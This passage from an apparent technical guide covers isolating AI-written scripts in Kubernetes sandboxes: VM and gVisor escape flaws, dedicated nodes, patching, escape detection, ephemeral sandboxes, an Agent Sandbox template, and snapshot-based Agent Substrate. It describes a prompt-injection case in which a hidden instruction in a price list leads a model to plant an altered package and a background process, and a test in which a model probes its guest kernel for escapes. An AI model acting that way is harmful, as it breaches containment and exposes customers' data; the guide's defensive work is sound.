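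This doesn't prove that gVisor is safer than a virtual machine, because the number of known flaws depends partly on how many people look for them. Kim alone found three of the five virtual machine escapes from 2026: ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape. Vercel's prizes drew more attention to virtual machines, and people might find more flaws in gVisor if it had a similar contest.

A fairer way to compare the sandboxes is by which of the serious flaws an attacker could reach from each kind. gVisor's usual method of intercepting system calls doesn't use KVM, so a script under gVisor would have no direct way to attack KVM. The node's kernel still forwards the sandbox's packets, so the script could reach a networking flaw there. But the Sentry normally builds those packets itself, which gives the script less control over them than an attacker has after taking over a guest kernel.

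### Ordinary containers are still weaker

Despite PwnEscape, virtual machines are still safer than ordinary containers, which share the node's kernel. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists four flaws or groups of flaws dated within three days of each other in May 2026, all of which could give an ordinary user root access on a vulnerable machine. Not all of them work from inside a container, but they indicate that a shared kernel gives an attacker many more chances than a virtual machine does.

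One of the four is Copy Fail, the flaw that a 732-byte Python script could exploit every time. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, listed shared Kubernetes clusters and sandboxes for AI-written code among the systems at highest risk from it, and advised their operators to move to microVMs or gVisor. The sandbox company E2B reported that its microVM sandboxes were not affected (Srnka, 2026, *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail*). E2B benefits from this conclusion, but it makes sense, because inside a microVM Copy Fail would give a script control of only the guest kernel.

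### Who is exposed on shared and dedicated nodes

Suppose the company with the data-analysis assistant has 200 customers and six physical nodes. At busy times, 60 customers each have one script running in a microVM. If the scheduler spreads the microVMs evenly, each node runs ten, alongside the company's other pods. One node also runs the assistant, the database and the payment service.

If a script escapes, the attacker can read all 200 customers' records and everything else on that node. The microVM makes an escape much harder, but it doesn't limit the damage if one succeeds.

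The company could instead reserve two nodes for sandboxes and use the other four for everything else. Each sandbox node would then have 30 microVMs. An escape would expose the spreadsheets of the 29 other customers on that node, up from nine, but not the database or the payment service. To separate customers completely, the company could give each one its own node, which could be a small cloud virtual machine.

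| | Shared node | Dedicated sandbox node | Separate node for each customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other customers' running scripts and files | 9 customers | 29 customers | None |
| Assistant's files and passwords | Exposed | On another node | On another node |
| Database | All 200 customers' records exposed | On another node | On another node |
| Payment service | Payment details and provider key exposed | On another node | On another node |
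| Effect of a host crash | The company's whole service stops | 30 scripts stop | One customer's script stops |

The dedicated nodes prevent most of the harm in this example without any new hardware, as long as the remaining four nodes have room for the company's other work. Some capacity may go unused, because the database can't use spare memory on a sandbox node. A separate node for each customer costs much more. At busy times, the company would need 60 nodes for scripts instead of two, though they could be far smaller. The boundary between customers would then be the cloud provider's hypervisor, which can also fail, as the flaw at DigitalOcean showed.

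Reserving nodes for sandbox pods requires two Kubernetes settings. A taint on a node keeps away pods without a matching toleration. But a toleration only permits a pod to use the node, so the sandbox pods also need a node selector, which stops the scheduler from placing them anywhere else. The operator should restrict who can add the toleration, or another team could put a sensitive pod on a sandbox node by mistake.

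Attackers may also try to attract valuable pods to a node they control. If the database's pod can run on any node with the label "trusted", an attacker with the kubelet's credential might add that label to the sandbox node. To control where such pods run, operators should use Kubernetes' protected group of labels, which a kubelet can't change when the standard node restrictions are on.

Even with dedicated nodes, the attacker can take the tokens of the cluster's own pods on the sandbox node and try to connect to the database over the network. The company therefore needs a firewall outside the sandbox nodes and should give the pods on those nodes as few permissions as possible.

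### Separate clusters and cloud accounts

Dedicated nodes still belong to the same cluster as the database. All nodes use the same API server, so a flaw there or a token with excessive permissions could give an attacker access to the rest of the cluster. If sandboxes run in a separate cluster, credentials stolen from a sandbox node don't work in the main cluster unless somebody has reused them.

A separate cloud account adds protection because the sandbox nodes' cloud permissions apply only to that account. If an operator accidentally gives a node permission to read all stored files, an attacker on that node can read the sandbox account's files but not the company's backups. The account can also have its own spending limits.

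The assistant still has to send scripts to the sandbox cluster and receive results. If it uses an administrator credential for both clusters, or if their private networks connect freely, separating the clusters achieves little. The assistant should use a service that only accepts a script and one customer's files and returns the output. It should also treat that output as untrusted, since an attacker who controls a sandbox node can change it.

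A second cluster adds software to update and monitor, and a small team may maintain two clusters less well than one. Dedicated nodes are a reasonable minimum for a company that runs code for several customers. A separate cluster and account make the most sense when the main cluster holds valuable data or when strangers can sign up and run code.

### Patching the hosts

Some Linux distributions now respond to kernel flaws within days. AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing on October 16, one day after news of PwnEscape. Another kernel flaw became public on October 21, and AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing two days later, according to its *ZDI-CAN-33367* (2026). Both times, it asked users to help test the kernels before releasing them for production.

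Other fixes take longer to reach operators. The Linux developers merged their fix for the DigitalOcean flaw on November 2, but fixed kernels did not come out until November 17, one day before Terra published its analysis. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* reports that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on November 21. The Hacker News (2026) dates the Zapscape fix to July 21, but distributions received advance notice through their private mailing list only on August 1. An attacker who watched changes to the Linux code could have had an 11-day head start on the distributions.

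DigitalOcean used live patching, which changes a running kernel without restarting the machine. Operators who can't do this have to restart their nodes, and dedicated nodes make that easier. The company in the example could stop sending new scripts to one sandbox node, wait for the current ones to finish, install the new kernel and restart, then do the same with the other node. If every script finishes within an hour, each node is ready to restart within an hour, and the database doesn't have to move.

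Until a fix arrives, operators can sometimes turn off the affected feature. For example, disabling nested virtualisation protects against the DigitalOcean flaw. If the feature is essential, as networking usually is, the safest temporary measure may be to stop running untrusted code on the affected nodes.

Who has to install updates depends on who owns the host. A cloud provider patches the physical machines under a company's virtual nodes, but the company usually has to update the nodes' own kernels or turn on a service that does so. An operator with physical nodes has to do both jobs.

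### Detecting an escape

An attack that only reads memory can be hard to detect, because nothing has to crash or change. When the DigitalOcean flaw became public, there was no guidance for checking whether anyone had already exploited it, according to The Hacker News. *How to defend ARM64 cloud infrastructure from ITScape* (Simmons, 2026) includes two rules in YARA, a format for recognising malicious files by their contents. Such rules can catch copies of a known attack but may miss rewritten versions.

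Operators have a better chance of noticing the preparations. In Vercel's early test, the model mapped the guest kernel, started a virtual machine and wrote a fuzzer. A script that adds up sales figures has no reason to do any of these things, so an operator could have them trigger an alarm and automatically stop the sandbox. This works less well for coding agents, which may have legitimate reasons to run unusual tools.

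Unexplained host crashes can also be signs of an attack on the kernel, because such attacks often fail before they succeed, and a failed attempt can crash the machine. If a sandbox node restarts unexpectedly, the operator should check which scripts were running and whether the same customer's code was running during earlier crashes.

Nodes should send their logs to another machine immediately, because an attacker who controls a node can delete or change local copies. Operators can also leave a fake password or cloud key on each sandbox node. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence that someone has read data from that node, even if the node's monitoring recorded nothing.

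## Why discard the environment after each use?

Strong boundaries limit what a script can reach while it runs. But a sandbox that stays in use for weeks can accumulate altered files, other people's data and working credentials. Many operators therefore use ephemeral sandboxes, which they create for one task or session and then delete. Deleting the sandbox removes most of what a script leaves in it, but doesn't undo harm that has already spread beyond it.

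### What deletion removes

Suppose the data-analysis assistant used one long-running sandbox shared by all customers. On Monday, a hidden instruction in a price list leads the model to write a script that alters one of the sandbox's Python packages and leaves a process running in the background. On Tuesday, another customer uploads its accounts, and the altered package processes them without the attacker needing a second injection. Deleting the sandbox after Monday's session would have removed both the altered package and the background process.

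Deleting the environment also keeps customers' data apart when nobody is attacking. Scripts leave temporary files behind, and a later script that opens every spreadsheet in a folder may include another customer's sales. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session because an earlier session can contaminate a later one when several users share a sandbox.

A sandbox's own credentials also become useless soon after it is deleted. Kubernetes revokes a pod's service account token about a minute after deletion, so a token stolen during a 20-minute session works for about 21 minutes at most. But a database password shared by all the sandboxes stays valid until someone changes it.

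Finally, every new sandbox starts in the same known state. An agent that breaks its Python installation affects only its own session. In training, a fresh sandbox also keeps files left by one attempt from affecting the next attempt's score. However, if the image contains a malicious package, every new sandbox will contain it too.

An operator has to decide how long one use lasts. Deleting the sandbox after every script is safest, but the scripts in a session often build on each other's files. Keeping one sandbox per customer protects other customers, but an injection in one session could corrupt that customer's results in a later one. For the assistant, one sandbox per session is a sensible compromise.

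### What deletion can't do

A script can upload a spreadsheet within a second of starting, and deleting the sandbox afterward won't undo the leak. Deletion also won't reverse changes the script made outside the sandbox, such as false records in a database or instructions planted in storage that later sessions read.

A short session limits how much a slow attack can steal. VMScape, the processor attack that read 32 bytes a second, would get only 9,600 bytes in five minutes, though that is the size of 300 encryption keys. PwnEscape, at 1,000 packets a second, would leak 9.6 MB in the same time. But an attack that gives a script control of the node may need only seconds. An attacker can also try again in another session, although the new sandbox may land on a different node.

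If a script has already escaped its container, deleting its pod doesn't remove the attacker from the node. The next sandbox there starts under the attacker's control, even if its image is clean, so the operator has to replace the node as well. Replacing sandbox nodes routinely, such as daily, limits how long an unnoticed attacker can stay on each one.

Deletion also destroys evidence, so the operator should copy the logs and scripts elsewhere while the sandbox is still running. If an alarm goes off, it may be better to cut the pod off from the network and examine it before deleting it.

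### Templates, pools and claims

An operator could build ephemeral sandboxes from ordinary pods, but would then have to write the software that creates, assigns and deletes them. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox provides this software. It adds four types of object to a cluster. The main one, called Sandbox, represents a single pod with a stable name and optional storage. The other three are for managing many similar sandboxes:

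1. The operator writes a SandboxTemplate, which describes the pod, including its image, runtime and limits.
2. A SandboxWarmPool starts a chosen number of sandboxes from the template and keeps them waiting.
3. When a customer starts a session, the assistant creates a SandboxClaim that names the pool. The controller, the program that manages these objects, assigns a waiting sandbox to the claim and starts a replacement for the pool.
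4. The assistant sends scripts to the sandbox through a router and receives their output.
5. At the end of the session, the assistant deletes the claim, and the controller deletes the sandbox.

A used sandbox never goes back into the pool, so the next customer always gets one that nobody has used.

The last step, terminating the sandbox, depends on the assistant. A code sample from Agent Sandbox does this even if a command fails, but the assistant itself might crash first. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a claim never expires unless it has a shutdown time. Every claim should have one, because a sandbox left behind by a crash could otherwise run for months with a customer's spreadsheet inside.

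If someone creates a sandbox directly, without a claim, the controller deletes the pod when the sandbox expires but by default keeps the Sandbox object and its disks. To remove the data as well, the operator has to set the shutdown policy to "Delete".

Agent Sandbox relies on gVisor or Kata to isolate code. Red Hat warns that without such a runtime, Agent Sandbox is not a hardened security boundary, because the code still runs on the node's kernel.

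### From launch to version 1.0

Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox that November as a project of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes community's group for running applications. Version 0.1.1 followed in February 2026. *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the project had reached version 0.4.3 by May 1. By then, strict network isolation was the default and templates supported persistent storage.

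On May 20, Google made its managed version generally available on its Kubernetes service, Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that the number of sandboxes on GKE had grown more than 16-fold in under five months, but doesn't give the starting number. Red Hat introduced its own build in July.

The installation instructions in Agent Sandbox's *Overview* now specify version 1.0.2, but the objects are still labelled beta (v1beta1), so operators should check old examples before copying them. In February, for example, Google's sample program requested a sandbox by specifying a template, but a claim must now specify a warm pool.

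### How fast and how large a warm pool is

Starting a sandbox took between half a second and 17 seconds in the tests described earlier, depending mostly on the runtime and on whether the node already had the image. A warm pool avoids this wait because its sandboxes are already running (Kubernetes, 2026). At the launch, Google gave a start-up time of under a second, up to 90 percent better than a cold start, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes*. Royal and Hockin later reported that one GKE cluster can hand out 300 sandboxes a second, 90 percent of them within 200 milliseconds.

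These are Google's own figures, and they measure how fast a cluster can hand over sandboxes that are already waiting. Refilling the pool is slower, and Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* gives a limit of about 70 to 85 new sandboxes a second for one pool. At 300 claims a second, a pool of 1,000 would be empty in under five seconds, so an operator who needed that rate continuously would have to split the load across four or five pools. Few operators need that rate; Amazon's training runs, for example, averaged fewer than three new sandboxes a second.

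Most companies can manage with a small pool. Suppose 60 of the assistant's customers have sessions open at busy times and each session lasts ten minutes, so six new sessions start every minute. If a replacement sandbox takes 17.4 seconds to become ready, an average of 1.74 sessions start in that time. With six sandboxes waiting and customers arriving at random, only about 1 customer in 100 would find the pool empty. If each sandbox reserves 1 GiB of memory, the pool takes up 6 GiB. A training program that starts 1,000 sandboxes at once would need a pool of 1,000 GiB to avoid any wait. GKE can reduce the memory needed by keeping some of the spare sandboxes in suspended virtual machines and using them to refill the pool.

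Waiting sandboxes can also become outdated. If the operator fixes a security flaw in the image and updates the template, the pool by default keeps the old sandboxes until somebody claims them, so the next six customers would get the flawed version. Setting the pool's update strategy to "Recreate" makes the controller replace waiting sandboxes immediately. Neither setting replaces a sandbox that a customer is already using.

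### A sandbox template, setting by setting

The template below suits the assistant's scripts. It applies most of the protections in a hardened sandbox published by Podala Narasimha, but uses the current version of the objects, reserves nodes and closes the network. The image address, port, labels and sizes are examples.

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
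metadata:
  name: sales-scripts
  namespace: script-sandboxes
spec:
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:
    - from:
      - podSelector:
          matchLabels: {app: sandbox-router}
      ports:
      - port: 8888
    egress: []
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      restartPolicy: Never
      nodeSelector: {workload: sandboxes}
      tolerations:
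      - {key: workload, value: sandboxes, effect: NoSchedule}
      securityContext:
        runAsUser: 1000
        runAsNonRoot: true
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      volumes:
      - name: work
        emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 512Mi}
      containers:
      - name: python
        image: registry.example.com/sales-python@sha256:<digest>
        readinessProbe:
          httpGet: {path: /, port: 8888}
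        resources:
          limits: {memory: 1Gi, cpu: "1", ephemeral-storage: 1Gi}
          requests: {memory: 1Gi, cpu: 250m, ephemeral-storage: 1Gi}
        securityContext:
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: work, mountPath: /workspace}
```

The table explains the settings in the same order.

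| Setting | Risk it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| `apiVersion`, `kind`, `name` | These identify the object as a template. Every sandbox gets the same settings, so nobody can forget one when creating a sandbox in a hurry. |
| `namespace` | A namespace of their own makes it easier to give the sandboxes no permissions and to enforce the restricted security level. |
| `ingress` | Only the router can connect to the sandbox, and only on one port, so other pods can't send it commands. The router must run in the same namespace. |
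| `egress: []` | The empty list blocks all outgoing connections, including DNS. A script can't upload a spreadsheet or contact the database. |
| `automountServiceAccountToken` | The sandbox contains no Kubernetes token for a script to steal. |
| `runtimeClassName` | gVisor handles the script's system calls, which makes flaws in the node's kernel harder to reach. |
| `restartPolicy` | After a crash, Kubernetes doesn't restart the container with working files that a script may have altered. The assistant claims a new sandbox instead. |
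| `nodeSelector`, `tolerations` | The sandbox runs only on reserved nodes, so a script that escapes doesn't find the database there. |
| `runAsUser`, `runAsNonRoot` | The script runs as an ordinary user, which blocks attacks that need root. Kubernetes refuses to start the container as root. |
| `seccompProfile` | The container runtime's standard filter blocks system calls that few programs need. It matters most if somebody later switches the template from gVisor to an ordinary container. |
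| `volumes`, `sizeLimit` | The working folder disappears with the pod. Kubernetes evicts the pod if the folder grows beyond 512 MiB. |
| `image` | The digest identifies the image's exact contents, so an attacker can't substitute a different image under the same name. |
| `readinessProbe` | Kubernetes marks the sandbox as ready only when the program that receives scripts responds. This guards against a failed start, not an attack. |
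| `limits` | An endless loop can use one processor at most, and a runaway script can't take the rest of the node's memory or disk. |
| `requests` | The memory request equals the limit, so the scheduler never promises the sandboxes more memory than the node has. The lower processor request keeps the pod in the Burstable class, so the kernel kills it before a Guaranteed pod. |
| `capabilities` | The container has none of root's separate powers, such as mounting disks. |
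| `readOnlyRootFilesystem` | A script can't alter Python or the installed packages that later scripts in the session will use. |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | A script can't gain powers by starting a program that has more of them. |
| `volumeMounts` | The working folder is the one place where scripts are meant to write. |

The claim, rather than the template, sets how long the sandbox lives, and the node's configuration limits how many processes a pod can start. A coding agent would need a less restrictive template, with more memory, more writable folders and access to a package service.

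### Google's sample and the current defaults

In February 2026, Google Cloud's guide to Agent Sandbox contained a template for version 0.1.0 that selected gVisor and reserved a quarter of a processor, 512 MiB of memory and 512 MiB of disk. The template set no resource limits, so a runaway script could have used all the free memory on its node, and it didn't turn off the service account token. The guide set resource limits and an ordinary user account for the router, which is trusted software, but not for the sandbox that ran untrusted code.

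The guide presented the template as a way to try out the software, and its use for real customers may not have been expected, but people do copy samples. The controller has since become safer, and the table shows what it now does when a template leaves out a setting.

| | Google's sample, February 2026 | Controller's default now | Template above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime | gVisor | The cluster's usual runtime | gVisor |
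| Service account token | Not turned off | Off | Off |
| Resource limits | None | None | Processor, memory and disk |
| Incoming connections | No rule | Only from the router | Only from the router |
| Outgoing connections | No rule | Public internet only | None |

The Agent Sandbox release notes for version 0.1.1, which came out after Google wrote the sample, list support for managing tokens and network policies. Claims can't add environment variables or disks unless the template allows it, which makes it harder for a careless developer to put a password in a sandbox. A claim that adds them can't use the warm pool, because Kubernetes has to set them before the pod starts.

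The default network rule is reasonable for coding agents because it blocks access to the company's internal network and the cloud metadata address, but it still lets a script send a customer's spreadsheet to any website. An operator also has to choose a runtime and set limits, because the controller does neither.

These defaults apply only to sandboxes created from a template. The shortest example in the project's current instructions creates a Sandbox directly and specifies only an image. On a typical cluster, that sandbox would run in an ordinary container with a service account token and no network policy.

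An operator can make the cluster reject such sandboxes. Google did this on its managed version by April. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists gVisor and a disabled token among the required settings. The February sample would have failed that check. For other clusters, Agent Sandbox provides an example policy that refuses any sandbox without gVisor. If the sandbox comes from a claim, the error appears only in the controller's log, so a developer may not know why the claim isn't working.

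Cloudfleet's *Agent Sandbox* offers a template with more safeguards than Google's example had. The template uses an ordinary user, read-only system files, no capabilities and no token, and each sandbox runs in a Kata virtual machine.

### Agents that need their files tomorrow

Ephemeral sandboxes suit an assistant that answers a question and then stops, but they are less suitable for a coding agent that has spent half an hour installing packages and will continue the next morning. Deleting the agent's environment wastes that time and may lose unfinished work.

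Agent Sandbox also serves these agents. Its main object resembles a small personal computer more than a disposable container. It has a fixed network name and can have disks that outlast the pod. The project presents this persistence as an advantage because an agent can reconnect to the same environment in a later session and find its packages and files still there.

An operator can also suspend a sandbox. The controller then deletes the pod but keeps the disks, and on resumption it starts a new pod from the current settings and attaches the old disks. This removes some of the dangers of a long-lived environment, because a malicious process doesn't survive and, if the operator has updated the sandbox's image, the new pod uses the fixed version. But altered files on the disks survive, and if one of them is a program the agent runs every morning, the attack resumes the next time the agent runs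 it.

A safer compromise is to keep the data and discard everything else. At the end of a session, the assistant could save the customer's cleaned spreadsheet and charts outside the sandbox, then load them into a new sandbox next time. A coding agent could save its changes to the repository and reinstall its packages from a fixed list. The saved files are still a risk, since a spreadsheet can contain the same hidden instruction as before, but an attacker has fewer places to hide malicious content in them than in a whole environment.

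Discarding the environment after each use is often practical, as TenonAgent showed by frequently deleting idle sandboxes, but it works less well when an agent has a long calculation or a test server running.

### Snapshots and Agent Substrate

If an agent has programs running, an operator can save a snapshot of the sandbox's memory and files. When the operator restores the snapshot, each program continues from the instruction where it stopped. GKE's Pod Snapshots feature suspends idle agents this way and resumes them within seconds.

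The main reason to discard the environment is cost. *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents* (Ibryam, 2026) estimates that an interactive agent can be idle for up to 95 percent of a session, often because it is waiting for a person. *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Google's Brandon Royal, who points out that someone who goes for coffee may come back in five minutes or in five days. Giving every such session its own pod reserves a lot of memory for idle agents.

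In May 2026, Google introduced Agent Substrate, an open-source project built around snapshots. It separates each session (an "actor") from the pod that runs it (a "worker"). Workers are already running when a session needs one. According to *Code Share*, a guide from kagent, a project that runs agents on Substrate, a worker hosts at most one actor at a time, and an actor can stop on one worker and resume on another. Substrate keeps the snapshot on the node during a short pause and puts it in object storage, a cloud service for storing files, during a longer suspension, according to DZone.

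Fussell (2026) gives a resumption time of under 500 milliseconds in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run*. On November 5, Bradstock (2026) announced version 1.0 and general availability on GKE in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, had accepted the project into its programme for early-stage software in October.

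In a demonstration, Agent Substrate ran about 250 sessions on 8 pods. Since each pod hosts one session at a time, no more than 3.2 percent of the sessions could be active at once. If agents are idle 95 percent of the time, 250 sessions would need an average of 12 or 13 pods, about a twentieth of the number needed without sharing. They would need more at busy moments.

### What a snapshot brings back

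A snapshot preserves whatever was in the sandbox, including the results of an attack. If a malicious script is running when Substrate suspends a session, it will be running again when the session resumes. Snapshots also give the attacker more time, because an agent that works for ten minutes a day may keep the same compromised environment for months. A microVM's snapshot includes its guest kernel, so restoring an old snapshot can bring back a kernel flaw that the operator has since fixed elsewhere.

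Secrets can be copied in the same way. A password in a program's memory is saved in the snapshot, so anyone who can read the snapshot storage can look for it. The problem is worse if many sessions start from one snapshot. Creating a template for a type of actor produces such a shared starting point, which kagent calls a golden snapshot. If a program had loaded a key before the snapshot was taken, every session would start with a copy of it. If the program had already set up its random number generator, different sessions might generate the same keys.

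Substrate also reuses workers across sessions, which ephemeral sandboxes were meant to avoid. If a script breaks out of its sandbox and takes over one of the eight worker pods, it can wait there for other customers' sessions. If Substrate picked workers at random, a session that resumed ten times would have about a 74 percent chance of landing on the compromised worker at least once.

Restoring an earlier state can also cause problems without an attack. In Fussell's example, an agent that pays refunds to customers crashes after a payment and resumes from a snapshot taken before that payment. The agent then has no record of the refund and may pay it again. Fussell recommends keeping a separate record of completed actions that the agent can check before acting.

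### How Substrate's supporters reply

Ibryam answers the concern about shared workers by pointing out that every active agent has its own gVisor or microVM sandbox, even though several agents take turns in the same pod. A script therefore has to break out of its sandbox before it can affect the next session. This is a good answer for ordinary scripts, but it makes the sandbox the main protection between customers who use the same worker. A flaw in gVisor or the microVM could then have wider consequences than in a pod that Kubernetes deletes after one session.

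The reply to the concern about secrets is stronger. Google's Benjamin Elder, whom Anthony also quotes, says credentials should never enter the sandbox. Substrate's gateway can add a key to an approved request, as Cloudflare's proxy does, so the snapshot doesn't contain the key. Substrate also gives each agent its own short-lived certificate. These measures don't protect passwords that a customer has typed into a spreadsheet, or keys that a program generates for itself.

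No setting can preserve a session's memory and also guarantee that it contains nothing harmful, but an operator can limit the damage. The operator should take golden snapshots from a clean image, before any untrusted code has run or any program has loaded a key. Using separate groups of workers for different customers stops code that escapes one customer's sandbox from reaching another customer's session through a shared worker. Snapshots can also expire, after which the agent has to start in a new environment with only its saved files. If an alarm has gone off during a session, the operator should keep the session's snapshot for investigation but never resume it.

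Substrate reached version 1.0 only a month ago, and most descriptions of its security come from people who build or promote it. For the data-analysis assistant, whose sessions are short and whose results fit in a few files, deleting the sandbox is simpler and safer. Snapshots make more sense for a company with thousands of agents that wait days for a reply, especially if they all belong to the same customer.
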